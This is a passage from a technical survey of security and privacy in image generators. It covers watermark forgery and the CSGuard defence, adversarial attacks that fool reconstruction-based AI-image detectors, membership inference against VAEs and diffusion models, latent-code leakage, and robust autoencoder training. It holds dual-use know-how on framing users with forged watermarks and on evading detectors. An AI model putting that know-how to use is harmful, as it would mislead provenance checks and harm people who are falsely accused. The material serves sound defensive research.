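A forger can frame a user by copying the watermark from the user's harmless picture onto an illegal one, because the company's records then link the illegal picture to that user. A forged watermark on a genuine photograph can also make a real event look fake, which Müller and colleagues illustrate with the moon landing.

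The false alarm rate makes the accusation more convincing than it should be. A company might report a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken match, but that figure covers only accidental matches. Once forgery is known to be easy, people who did make harmful pictures can also claim they were framed.

### CSGuard: a secret matrix in every inversion

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, try to stop outsiders from carrying out a valid inversion. They add a secret matrix A to Gaussian Shading, one for each user. Multiplying a code by A gives a shorter list of measurements, as in compressed sensing, a technique for recording a signal with fewer numbers than it contains. Partway through generation, the company records the measurements of the estimated clean code, y = Aẑ₀. At every later step it corrects the estimate to keep them fixed:

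$$\hat z_0'=\hat z_0-A^{+}(A\hat z_0-y)$$

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and the correction is the smallest change that gives Aẑ₀′ = y. With the default settings, this fixes the values of about 13,100 measurements of a 16,384-number code. To verify a picture, the company computes y from the picture's own code and applies the same correction during inversion. An outsider without A follows a different path and recovers distorted noise.

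Reading a CSGuard mark depends on the secret matrix and on measurements of the picture's code. CSGuard doesn't tie the mark to the picture's content, because the verifier calculates y from whatever picture it receives and never compares it with the original.

When the forger used Stable Diffusion 2.1 against SDXL and generated new pictures from the estimated noise, 91 to 100 per cent of forgeries passed under six earlier schemes, compared with 28.12 per cent under CSGuard. The share of correct message bits in forgeries was 88.8 per cent with plain Gaussian Shading and 70.3 per cent with CSGuard.

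The drop in correct bits is a real improvement, but the 28 per cent figure is fragile. The reported rates are almost all multiples of one thirty-second, which suggests that each test used only 32 pictures. Nine successes out of 32 are compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 45 per cent. The figure also depends on the detection threshold. Lai and colleagues set CSGuard's false alarm rate at one in ten billion and left the earlier schemes at their default settings. With a 256-bit message, that rate requires about 70 per cent of the bits to match, while the one-in-a-million rate common for Gaussian Shading requires about 65 per cent. The average forgery matched 70.3 per cent, so many more would probably pass at the 65 per cent threshold.

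The defence mostly fails if the forger's model belongs to the same family as the company's. A forger using Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded in 87.5 per cent of cases against version 1.5 and 93.75 per cent against version 2.1.

Lai and colleagues don't test CSGuard against the attack by Jain and colleagues, and nothing in its design rules that attack out. The forger brings a picture's code close to that of a properly marked picture without inverting anything, and the verifier, which holds the matrix A, then does the inversion. Nearly identical codes should give nearly identical noise, with or without the matrix. CSGuard may shrink the region of accepted codes, but the forger already has a marked picture whose code lies inside it.

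CSGuard makes generation less than 1 per cent slower and lowers the share of correct bits in genuine pictures from 100 to 96.15 per cent, although the verifier still detected every one. Fixing the measurements for more of the generation process would reduce forgeries further, but at the extreme it destroys the mark. Each matrix has about 215 million entries and must stay secret. Attribution is also much slower, because CSGuard needs a separate inversion for each suspected user's matrix, whereas plain Gaussian Shading needs only one inversion before comparing the message with every user's.

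### Other replies to forgery

A company can also look for traces of the forger's stand-in model. In *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that any mismatch between that model and the company's leaves an error in the recovered noise that no amount of computation can remove. Their bound adds a KL divergence to a squared error, which has different units, so the size of the predicted error means little. An unavoidable error wouldn't prevent forgery, because verifiers tolerate some error. It could still expose forgeries, and the paper proposes checking the direction and local structure of the noise before reading the watermark.

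Lai and colleagues found that a similar check separated genuine from forged pictures with 100 per cent accuracy when the attacking and target models came from different families. Accuracy was about 80 per cent when Stable Diffusion 2.1 was used to attack version 1.5 or itself.

Content-bound watermarks depend on what the picture shows. *SemBind* (2026) trains a private network that gives similar codes to pictures from the same prompt. It appeared four months before CSGuard, which was presented as the first forgery-resistant scheme. The newer *IRIS* (2026) derives the mark from the finished picture's content and keeps no record of individual pictures. In principle, this addresses the gap in CSGuard, because a mark copied from a picture of a cat should not match a picture of the moon landing. A forger could still try a harmful change that is too small to alter the description of the content.

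### Detectors based on reconstruction error

Reconstruction-based detectors work on pictures without a watermark. A latent diffusion model's picture is the decoder's output for some code z, so x = D(z). If the encoder recovers z almost exactly, the decoder will rebuild the picture almost exactly too. A camera photograph usually contains detail that the decoder can't produce. AEROBLADE, the simplest of these detectors, therefore computes

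$$s(x)=d\big(x,D(E(x))\big)$$

where d is the perceptual distance LPIPS. A low score suggests that the picture came from a generator with this autoencoder. To cover several generators, the detector tries several autoencoders and keeps the lowest score. No training is necessary.

Plain pictures, such as those of a clear sky, are easy to reconstruct whether they are real or generated. HFI corrects for this by subtracting the reconstruction error of a blurred copy. RDD also compares the picture with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated pictures harder to reconstruct but has little effect on real ones.

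In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked all three detectors with an untargeted latent attack and an output attack that increases the LPIPS distance between the altered picture and its reconstruction. Neither attack uses the detector itself.

The tests used 300 pictures generated by Midjourney, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 100 real photographs. At a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUC generally fell to chance level (0.5) or below. Attacks on one autoencoder also worked when the detector used another. Midjourney's autoencoder isn't public, but attacks through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder worked on Midjourney pictures. Light JPEG compression or blurring helped the detectors slightly, while stronger processing made them worse.

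The output attack was stronger but more visible. At 3/255, its altered pictures had an LPIPS distance of about 0.38 from the originals, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack. Demchenko and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible in their summary, but concede in their results that the output attack's perturbations are more apparent.

They argue that the weakness is inherent because the autoencoder is effectively the classifier. Anyone who generates a picture with an open model already has that autoencoder and can compute its gradients. An attack that raises the reconstruction error affects every detector that relies on this error, including future ones. The attack transferred across three detectors and several autoencoders, which supports this.

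The argument applies less clearly to detectors that use a second signal. The full version of RDD also measures how well a denoiser handles the picture's code. On 100 Midjourney pictures, this score became more useful as the perturbation grew, because the altered codes were unusual inputs for the denoiser. The score offset part of the latent attack but helped much less against the output attack, and neither attack targeted the denoiser. A detector could also flag unusually high errors, but an attacker could stop once the error reaches the range of real photographs.

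All of these tests made generated pictures look real, but the same principle suggests that making real pictures look generated is easier. Passing a real photograph through the autoencoder once turns it into a decoder output, which the autoencoder should then rebuild unusually well. A detector of this kind could therefore label a real scene as generated, an error that a forged watermark would also cause.

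## How the latent map leaks information about training data and inputs

AEROBLADE and similar detectors use reconstruction error to judge whether a generator made an image. The same error can reveal whether an image was in an autoencoder's training set, because the autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images slightly better than new ones. This is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has an item tries to learn only whether it was in a model's training set.

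Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, proof that someone's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) traces membership inference to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that they could detect a person's DNA in a pooled sample by comparing that person's genotype with the pool's averages. Membership inference can also help people check whether a company honoured a deletion request, and help artists look for evidence that a company trained on their work.

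### Measuring an attack at a low false alarm rate

An attack gives each item a score, such as its reconstruction error. Researchers test the attack on members of the training set and on held-out items from the same source. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random held-out item.

The true-positive rate at 1 per cent false positives is a stricter measure. Researchers set the threshold so that at most 1 per cent of held-out items pass as members, then measure the share of real members that pass. Guessing would find 1 per cent of them. This measure matters most for privacy because the harm comes from confident claims about particular people, which an attacker who is often wrong can't make.

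One attack can have a higher AUC than another but find fewer of the training pictures at a low false-positive rate. In one experiment in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, an attack called SimA had an AUC of 0.935, and a simpler attack based on the training loss had 0.920. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, however, SimA found 20.38 per cent of the training pictures, while the simpler attack found 40.77 per cent.

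Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can be too high when members are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate pictures were in the training set. An attack that finds 20 per cent of members at this rate would correctly flag 200 pictures and wrongly flag 990, so about five in six flagged pictures would be false positives. Published tests usually contain equal numbers of members and non-members, which hides this problem.

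### The reconstruction attack on VAEs

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, attacked VAEs by measuring how well they rebuild a candidate picture. The encoder gives a distribution of codes for the picture x. The attacker draws n codes from it, decodes each one, and averages the distance to the original:

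$$e(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|D(z_i)-x\|,\qquad z_i\sim q(z|x)$$

This is close to the reconstruction term in the VAE's training loss, which training directly reduced only for members of the training set. The attacker has to run both the encoder and the decoder but needs no gradients. In preliminary tests, 300 latent draws per image were enough.

In each test, the attacker received 100 members and 100 non-members and labelled the 100 pictures with the lowest errors as members. In a second task, meant for a regulator, the attacker received the same pictures already sorted into two sets and had to say which set came from the training data. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time in both tasks.

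| Training pictures | Correct labels for single pictures | Correct choice between two sets |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 70.1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 56.9% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.5% | 100% |

The second task is easier because differences in difficulty between pictures largely average out over 100 of them, while the small advantage of training pictures remains. A regulator could therefore detect the use of a whole collection even if the evidence about any one picture were weak.

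The near-perfect result on CIFAR-10 comes from a VAE that had memorised a good deal about its training pictures without learning to make new ones. Hilprecht and colleagues trained each VAE on only a tenth of its dataset to provoke overfitting, which left 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 VAE generated pictures too blurry to show any identifiable objects.

More training data reduced the leak. When the MNIST model trained on 40 per cent of the data instead of 10 per cent, attack accuracy on single pictures fell from 70.1 to 57.4 per cent, but the success rate on the regulator's task was still 98.5 per cent. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also helped. Keeping half of the neurons active lowered the two figures to 53.8 and 86.0 per cent, but made the generated pictures blurrier.

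An attacker who can't run the encoder can still use generated pictures to infer whether a candidate picture was in the training data. Hilprecht and colleagues drew a million samples from each model and counted how many were very close to the candidate. Against the MNIST VAE, this attack classified about 60 per cent of single pictures correctly and, when given sets of pictures, almost always picked the one from the training data. It was much weaker on CIFAR-10, at 52 per cent for single pictures, because blurry samples rarely resemble any training picture closely.

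### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one item can affect the trained model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one item and any set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(X)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in S]+\delta$$

In differential privacy, ε limits the privacy loss, and δ is a small allowance for that limit failing. Lower values of both give stronger protection. The usual method limits the length of each picture's gradient during training and adds Gaussian noise, so no single picture can change the model much.

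The definition also caps every membership attack, known or unknown. Do and Alabi derive

$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\epsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

With a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an attack can identify at most 2.7 per cent of members if ε = 1 and 55 per cent if ε = 4. Once ε exceeds about 4.6, the limit is above 100 per cent and no longer constrains the attack.

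Bernau, Robl and Kerschbaum (2022), in *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference*, tested differentially private training against the reconstruction attack. They measured the attack by its average precision, which summarises, across all thresholds, the share of items labelled as members that really are members; guessing gives 0.5. To judge the VAE, they trained a classifier to recognise people from generated faces and tested it on real faces.

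On a dataset of celebrity faces, the attack on the ordinary VAE had a perfect average precision of 1. Private training with ε ≈ 10⁸ lowered this to about 0.75, and the classifier recognised 52 per cent of the test faces. At ε ≈ 10⁵, average precision fell to about 0.6 and recognition to 31 per cent. Classifiers trained on real faces recognised 78 per cent with 20 people to tell apart and 66 per cent with 50. At ε ≈ 350, the decoder had stopped using the codes altogether.

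None of these values of ε gives a meaningful guarantee. The protection at ε ≈ 10⁵ was measured against only one attack, and a better attack might overcome it. The dataset was also small, with at most about 1,400 training pictures, so the noise had to hide a larger contribution from each picture.

Some VAEs do not leak this way. On motion-sensor recordings, the attack reached an average precision of only 0.52, even without privacy training. Bernau and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of records per class and the VAE's tendency to learn general trends in movement instead of exact values.

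### SimA: membership from one predicted noise vector

In a latent diffusion model, both the autoencoder and the denoiser can leak information about the training data. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) showed in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* that an attacker can often tell whether an example was in the training set from a single output of the denoiser.

Their reasoning starts from a denoiser that has minimised its training loss perfectly on N training codes z₁ to z_N. Given a code z scaled to noise level t, but with no noise added, it would predict

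$$\varepsilon^*(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z,t)=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\Big(z-\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iz_i\Big),\qquad w_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{\alpha_t\|z-z_i\|^2}{2(1-\alpha_t)}\Big)$$

where α_t falls as the noise grows, as in diffusion inversion. The weights w_i sum to one and favour the training codes closest to z. If z is itself a training code and the noise level is low, nearly all the weight falls on z, so the difference in brackets is close to zero. If z is new, the weighted average usually lies somewhere else and the predicted noise is larger.

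SimA scores an image by the length of the predicted noise, ‖ε_θ(z,t)‖, and a small value suggests that the image was in the training set. A denoiser that matched the ideal denoiser exactly could only reproduce its training images, so a useful model must differ from it. The attack works to the extent that the real network still resembles the ideal near the latent codes of its training images.

The attacker must be able to submit any code and noise level to the denoiser and read the whole output. The attacker also needs the encoder and, for a text-to-image model, a caption. Anyone can do this with a published model such as Stable Diffusion, but not with a service that returns only finished pictures. Rao and colleagues present the method mainly as a way for developers to audit their own models.

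### Decoder distortion and memorisation

The same three researchers published *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* two months later. The paper examines whether the decoder's geometry predicts which training codes the diffusion model memorises. Earlier attacks had treated the latent space like another set of pixels.

Decoder distortion is the factor by which the decoder expands volume around a latent code. It equals the square root of the determinant of the pullback metric or, equivalently, the product of the decoder Jacobian's singular values. In a two-dimensional latent space, a decoder that stretches one direction tenfold and leaves the other unchanged has a distortion of 10. If it also shrinks the other direction tenfold, the distortion is 1 because areas stay the same.

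The codes in the ImageNet experiments have 4,096 numbers, so computing every singular value for every picture would take too long. The researchers instead added the logarithms of the 20 largest:

$$S_{20}(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log s_i$$

To find the 20 largest singular values, they passed 50 random directions back and forth through the Jacobian and its transpose, which amplifies the most stretched directions without building the full matrix. But 20 of 4,096 values measure only the strongest stretching. In the two-direction example, keeping only the largest singular value would give both decoders the same score, although their distortions differ tenfold.

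The researchers sorted training and held-out pictures together into four groups by distortion and ran the membership attack SimA within each group. The AUC was higher in the high-distortion groups. The gap was large on CIFAR-10, where distortion varies a lot between pictures, and small on the CelebA faces, where it hardly varies. On ImageNet, the groups ranked differently at the lowest noise levels, up to about level 70 of 1,000, but the researchers discount those levels because membership attacks are unreliable there.

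### Removing the least influential numbers

The paper also tests whether some numbers within a code leak more than others. It measures the influence of number i by how much the decoded picture changes when that number changes:

$$\mathrm{Infl}_i(z)=\Big\|\frac{\partial D(z)}{\partial z_i}\Big\|^2=G_{ii}(z)$$

This is the i-th entry on the diagonal of the pullback metric. To estimate all the entries at once, the researchers drew a random vector v with one number per colour value, computed J_Dᵀv by working backwards through the decoder, and squared each entry of the result. On average, the squares equal the influences. They used eight such vectors per picture, which for normal draws gives a typical error of about 50 per cent. The ranking can therefore separate latent numbers with very different influence, but not those with similar influence.

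They then removed the least influential 40 per cent of the numbers in the denoiser's output before computing its length, and removed a random 40 per cent as a control. The table shows SimA's results. The first three models were trained from scratch on codes, and the last three are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on small datasets.

| Training pictures | AUC: all numbers | Random 40% removed | Least influential 40% removed | Members found at 1% false positives: all numbers | Random 40% removed | Least influential 40% removed |
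|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 19.88% | 15.92% | 24.56% |
| CelebA | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 11.09% | 10.20% | 17.03% |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 3.87% | 4.16% | 7.77% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 20.38% | 17.99% | 52.04% |
| MS-COCO | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.969 | 29.80% | 28.12% | 49.44% |
| Flickr | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 2.59% | 2.79% | 3.49% |

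Removing randomly chosen numbers from the vector lowered the AUC on every dataset. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, it helped very slightly on ImageNet and Flickr, but removing the least influential numbers helped more. Shortening the vector therefore can't explain the improvement. Removing the least influential numbers also improved three other attacks on all six datasets.

The jump from 20.38 to 52.04 per cent on Pokémon is the most striking result but one of the least certain. The test had only 416 or 417 held-out pictures, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent allows four mistakes, and one unusual picture can shift the threshold. The reported figure is also the best over a range of noise levels, which favours lucky thresholds. SimA was unusually weak on this test without the filter. An attacker who chose the best of the four attacks would have found 40.77 per cent of members without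 the filter and 53.00 per cent with it, a much smaller gain.

A further test on ImageNet is better evidence that the ranking matters. Using only the most influential tenth of the numbers in the latent code, the attack identified 6.78 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, compared with 3.96 per cent using the whole code. With only the least influential tenth, it identified 2.21 per cent, with an AUC of 0.547. The AUC was highest when the filter removed 40 per cent of the numbers, as in the main experiments, but the true-positive rate was highest when it removed 70 per cent.

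The filter needs the decoder but not the denoiser's weights, so publishing the decoder makes the attack stronger even if the developer keeps the diffusion model on a server that answers queries to the denoiser. The filter also raised SimA's AUC by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points on models that use a discrete tokenizer's autoencoder, where the researchers took the decoder's derivatives at the rounded codes.

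### Whether the decoder's geometry causes the leak

These results show that decoder geometry predicts where a latent diffusion model leaks. They are weaker evidence that the geometry *causes* the leak, because pictures with high distortion also tend to contain more fine detail (the correlation was 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet). A diffusion model might memorise more about detailed pictures regardless of the decoder, because they are more distinctive. Comparing pictures with equal detail but different distortion would help to separate the two explanations.

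CelebA is the exception: distortion had a correlation of −0.29 with fine detail and −0.87 with coarse structure. But distortion varies so little between these faces that CelebA is a weak test of whether more distorted pictures leak more. The filter still improved SimA's AUC on CelebA by 3.5 points, one of its two largest gains. This is possible because the filter depends on differences between numbers within one code, which can be large even when all the faces have about the same total distortion.

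The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 and CelebA autoencoders on the members themselves, and the reconstruction attack shows that a VAE can treat its own training pictures differently. Some of the leak seen in the diffusion model might therefore originate in the autoencoder. The filter also worked in the ImageNet and Stable Diffusion experiments, which used public autoencoders that the researchers did not train on the members. So the general finding doesn't depend on this flaw, but the sizes of the effects on CIFAR-10 and CelebA might.

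Fine-tuning on small sets also makes leakage easier to find. The Pokémon model trained for 15,000 steps on about 416 pictures, so it trained on each one at least 36 times, compared with 40 times for MS-COCO's 2,500 pictures and 20 times for Flickr's 10,000. Flickr, the largest set with the least repetition, leaked far less than the other two, and even the filtered attack found only 3.49 per cent of its members. The results matter for people who fine-tune a generator on a few hundred private pictures. They are weak evidence of how much Stable Diffusion leaks about the huge collection its developers first trained it on.

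The paper offers two conflicting explanations for the decoder's role. It first suggests that influential numbers receive a stronger training signal through the reconstruction path. But developers freeze the autoencoder before training the diffusion model, whose loss compares noise in latent space, so no signal passes through the decoder. The paper's discussion acknowledges this and points instead to how the autoencoder distributes its codes. That explanation is more plausible. Training an encoder to rebuild pictures rewards it for storing details specific to one picture in numbers that strongly affect the decoder's output, and a diffusion model could then memorise those details without using the decoder.

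A stronger test would change only the autoencoder. The September 2025 work came closer to this. According to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, it found that varying the regularisation of the latent space substantially changed vulnerability to membership inference. Regularisation here means the pressure that keeps codes close to the prior, such as the KL term. The result is good evidence that the choice of autoencoder affects privacy, but it doesn't single out distortion, because changing the KL weight alters several properties of the codes at once.

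Methods developed for models that work directly on pixels may not carry over to latent models. An earlier study by Lian and colleagues improved attacks on pixel models by suppressing fine detail in the denoised picture. SimA reports that the same technique made attacks on Stable Diffusion less effective. On the Pokémon dataset, the loss-based attack found 19.90 per cent of members instead of 40.77 per cent. This fits the filter's results, since the decoder's most stretched directions appear to produce fine detail, and suppressing that detail would also remove the evidence of membership.

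### DIME: when a new picture looks memorised

SimA can mistake a new picture for a training picture if similar training pictures surround it. Suppose two training pictures have codes −1 and 1, and the attacker tests a picture with code 0. The ideal denoiser weights both training codes equally, so their average is 0 and it predicts no noise, as it would for a training picture.

Do and Alabi correct for this in DIME, published in August 2026. They calculate the expected squared distance between the candidate and a training item drawn with the weights w_i. For a candidate x and training items x_i, this splits exactly into two parts:

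$$\alpha_t\Big\|x-\sum_iw_ix_i\Big\|^2+\alpha_t\sum_iw_i\Big\|x_i-\sum_jw_jx_j\Big\|^2$$

The first part measures how far the weighted average is from the candidate, which is what SimA detects. The second measures how widely the nearby training items spread around their average. In the example, the first part is zero, but the second is α_t, which is nearly 1 at low noise, so the candidate no longer looks like a member.

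The attacker can't compute the spread directly without the training set. For the ideal denoiser, however, it is tied to the trace of the denoiser's Jacobian J, the sum of the entries on its diagonal:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J)=\frac{d}{\sigma_t}-\frac{V}{\sigma_t^3}$$

where d is the number of values in the input, V the spread and σ_t = √(1 − α_t). A wide spread lowers the trace. DIME shifts the input slightly in random directions and measures how far the prediction moves along each shift, which estimates the trace without gradients. The same queries also supply the first part, so the whole attack can run with only two.

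On CIFAR-10, DIME identified 50.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate using 31 queries, compared with 16.1 per cent for a version of SimA that averages over 30 queries. On CelebA, the figures were 18.8 and 12.9 per cent. Do and Alabi chose each attack's settings on half of the data and measured success on the other half, which is fairer than reporting the result at the best noise level. But choosing DIME's weights requires known members, which an outsider may not have.

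On ImageNet, DIME found 14.3 per cent of members with two queries, against 9.3 per cent for the best version of SimA. This result is less reliable because the members came from the original ImageNet and the held-out pictures from ImageNetV2, a later collection. An attack can score well partly by telling the collections apart, especially if the attacker tunes its settings on examples of both.

All of these models work directly on pixels, so the experiments don't show how DIME performs on latent diffusion models. The mathematics also applies to latent codes, but how crowded they are depends on the autoencoder as well as the pictures. Combining DIME with the decoder filter would be a natural next test.

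Do and Alabi also tried differentially private training on 1,000 CelebA pictures. Without it, DIME had an AUC of 0.869 and found 22.4 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false positive rate. At ε = 1, 4 and 10, DIME and four other attacks all had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53, and none found more than 1.8 per cent of members. The result at ε = 10 is encouraging because the formal limit on attack success rules nothing out at that setting. But the comparison does not cover the quality of the generated faces, which the earlier VAE experiments suggest would suffer under private training.

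*Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (2026) proposes a different defence and reports a favourable balance between privacy, image quality and computing time on latent diffusion models and Stable Diffusion 3. The decoder filter would be a useful test of such defences, since it strengthened every attack it was combined with.

### What an intercepted code reveals about its input

A latent code also leaks information about the picture it came from, whether or not that picture was in any training set. Anyone who intercepts the code and has the decoder can reconstruct the same picture as the intended receiver. The message authentication code suggested earlier detects tampering but doesn't hide the latent code, so the sender has to encrypt the latent code to keep the picture private.

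Keeping the decoder secret is weak protection if an attacker can use the encoder. The attacker can encode a large collection of their own pictures and train a new decoder D′ on the resulting pairs:

$$\min_{D'}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|D'(E(x))-x\|^2$$

The attacker needs only pictures similar to those they want to recover, not the original training data or the encoder's weights. The best decoder under this loss returns the average of all pictures that share the code, so it shows clearly what the code determines and blurs the rest. A generative decoder could replace the blur with sharp detail, but that detail would be made up, so a recovered number plate or a stranger's face might look convincing but be wrong.

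An attacker who has the encoder's weights could instead search for a picture whose code matches the intercepted one, as in a targeted latent attack. Because very different pictures can match the code equally well, the attacker has to restrict the search to natural-looking pictures, for example by running it through a generative model.

These methods matter for split inference, in which a phone runs the first layers of a network on a photograph and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. The phone never sends the photograph itself, but the company that runs the server usually supplied the phone's half of the network, so it can create as many training pairs as it wants. Encryption in transit protects the user from eavesdroppers but not from this company.

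An attacker who can't reconstruct an image may still be able to infer facts about it from its latent code. Kos and colleagues trained simple classifiers on VAE codes, and Loughzali and colleagues trained them on medical image tokens. These classifiers recognised most digits and diseases in unaltered images. Anyone who intercepted such codes and had labelled examples could train a similar classifier without decoding any images.

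TiTok encodes each picture as 128 tokens, which take up only 1,664 bits (208 bytes), but a code this short isn't necessarily private. Withholding the codebook would add little privacy, because each index always stands for the same entry, so an attacker with enough pairs of pictures and tokens can learn what the indices mean.

The noise in a VAE limits what a code reveals, provided that the sender transmits a random draw rather than the mean. The average information in such a draw can't exceed the average KL term over the training pictures. For the clothing VAE that Kuzina and colleagues trained, this average was 15.1 nats, or about 22 bits. That is far less information than a picture contains, but 16 bits are enough to identify one of the dataset's 60,000 training pictures. Large image generators give the KL term almost no weight, so their codes can carry far more information.

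A sender can deliberately add more noise. Bernau and colleagues tested a VAE that keeps each mean between −3 and 3 and sets a minimum noise level, using it to alter face pictures before another model trained on them. With strong noise, the altered pictures kept the main facial features but lost the background. The reconstruction attack became weaker, and a classifier trained on the altered pictures did better than before, partly because the simplified faces were easier to tell apart.

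A strong guarantee would require much more noise. For a single number between −3 and 3, the standard formula with ε = 1 and δ = 0.001 gives

$$\sigma=\frac{6\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\epsilon}\approx 23$$

The noise would be nearly eight times as large as the largest possible mean. Protecting a whole code of d numbers would increase the noise needed on each number by another factor of √d, which is 64 for a code of 4,096 numbers. With that much noise, the receiver could recover almost nothing from the code either.

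## Training autoencoders to resist manipulation

Noise can make an autoencoder harder to attack even at levels far below what a formal privacy guarantee requires. Some training-time defences therefore change how noisy the codes are or how they are arranged, while others train the encoder on altered images.

### A larger β

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that a VAE whose encoder adds very little noise can behave like a lookup table. If every training image has its own tiny region of latent space, neighbouring codes may decode to unrelated images without raising the training loss. A larger β makes the codes noisier and forces them to overlap, so small shifts in a code change the decoded image less, as in the blob experiment of Burgess and colleagues.

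In the models that Kuzina and colleagues trained on images of clothing in 2021, raising β from 1 to 10 cut the average KL term from 15.1 to 3.9 nats. At β = 10, a code therefore carried at most about 5.6 bits on average, enough to distinguish only about 50 images. The negative log-likelihood of test images also worsened, rising from 233.9 to 250.6. Even at large β, the attacks pulled reconstructions towards the target.

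### Penalising dependence between code numbers

If the prior treats the code numbers as independent, as a standard normal does, the gap between the aggregate posterior q(z) and the prior splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_jq(z_j)\Big)+\sum_jD_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the total correlation. It measures how strongly the code numbers depend on one another across the dataset, and is zero only when they are independent. For two normally distributed numbers with correlation r, it equals −½ log(1 − r²), which is 0.14 at r = 0.5 and 0.83 at r = 0.9.

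A β-VAE multiplies the whole KL term by β, so a higher β also increases the penalty on information that reconstructions need. A β-TCVAE gives extra weight only to the total correlation, so its reconstructions lost less quality than the β-VAE's as β rose in the comparison by Willetts and colleagues.

The connection between independent code numbers and robustness is indirect. On CelebA faces at β = 10, the β-VAE's noise had reached a ceiling but the β-TCVAE's had not, so the β-TCVAE's codes could overlap more. Willetts and colleagues attribute the robustness to this overlap rather than to disentanglement, the tendency of each number to track one property of the scene, which did not noticeably improve.

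In attacks on models of simple shapes, chairs and 3D faces, a penalty weight β above 1 left the attacker with a much higher final loss. In many cases the loss began to fall again at very large β, so a stronger penalty is not always safer. The penalty also does not help against an attacker who edits latent codes directly, since Lu and Chen found that heavily penalised models were slightly easier to damage that way.

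### Seatbelt-VAE

Seatbelt-VAE applies the penalty to a hierarchical VAE, which has several levels of codes, z¹ to z^L, and can store more detail. In the simplest hierarchical design the decoder reads only the lowest level. The penalty did not bring the same robustness there, probably because an attacker needs to control only that level. Seatbelt-VAE's decoder reads every level, and training maximises

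$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,z^1,\dots,z^L)}{q(z^1,\dots,z^L|x)}\right]-(\beta-1)\,D_{KL}\Big(q(z^L)\,\Big\|\,\prod_jq(z^L_j)\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary VAE objective for several levels, and the penalty applies only to the top level. With a single level, the whole objective is the same as the β-TCVAE's.

In one example, the attacker tried to make each model decode one celebrity's face as another's. The ordinary VAE produced a face much like the target. The β-TCVAE's output did not look like the target, but it did not look much like the original either. Seatbelt-VAE still reconstructed the original person.

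Willetts and colleagues report that at the largest β the attacker's final loss grew about ten-million-fold on chairs and 3D faces. This figure exaggerates the protection. The loss includes a KL divergence summed over all levels, which measures gaps relative to the encoder's noise and can be enormous even between two ordinary images. The loss is also not scaled by the gap before the attack. The negative log-likelihood of the target picture, which is closer to what a viewer would notice, only doubled.

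Classifiers that read the codes give a clearer measure. The attacker moved each image's code towards that of an image with a different label.

| Accuracy | VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, no attack | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| SVHN, attacked | 15% | 46% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 16% | 26% | 39% |

Seatbelt-VAE was the most accurate under attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy without an attack was nine percentage points lower than the plain VAE's.

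### Filling the gaps with mixup

Khan and Storkey proposed mixup to fill empty regions of latent space without a large β. Training takes two images with codes z_i and z_j, draws a weight α, and forms a blended image and a blended code:

$$x_m=\alpha x_i+(1-\alpha)x_j,\qquad z_m=\alpha z_i+(1-\alpha)z_j$$

It then adds a penalty to the VAE's loss:

$$\|z_m-E(x_m)\|+\|D(z_m)-x_m\|$$

The first term makes the encoder map the blended image to the blended code, and the second makes the decoder return the blended image. About four in ten blends take at least 90 per cent of their content from one image, because the distribution of α favours values near 0 and 1.

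If the encoder met the first condition exactly, moving along the line from one image to the other would change the code at a constant rate, but an attacker can move off that line. The blends also teach the decoder to return overlaid images of a shoe and a shirt at the midpoint between them, which is predictable but not a plausible item of clothing.

Mixup reduced the encoder's spectral radius on images of digits and clothing. The only evidence that reconstructions stay sharp is example pictures, and Khan and Storkey acknowledge that some empty regions may remain.

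### Smooth encoders

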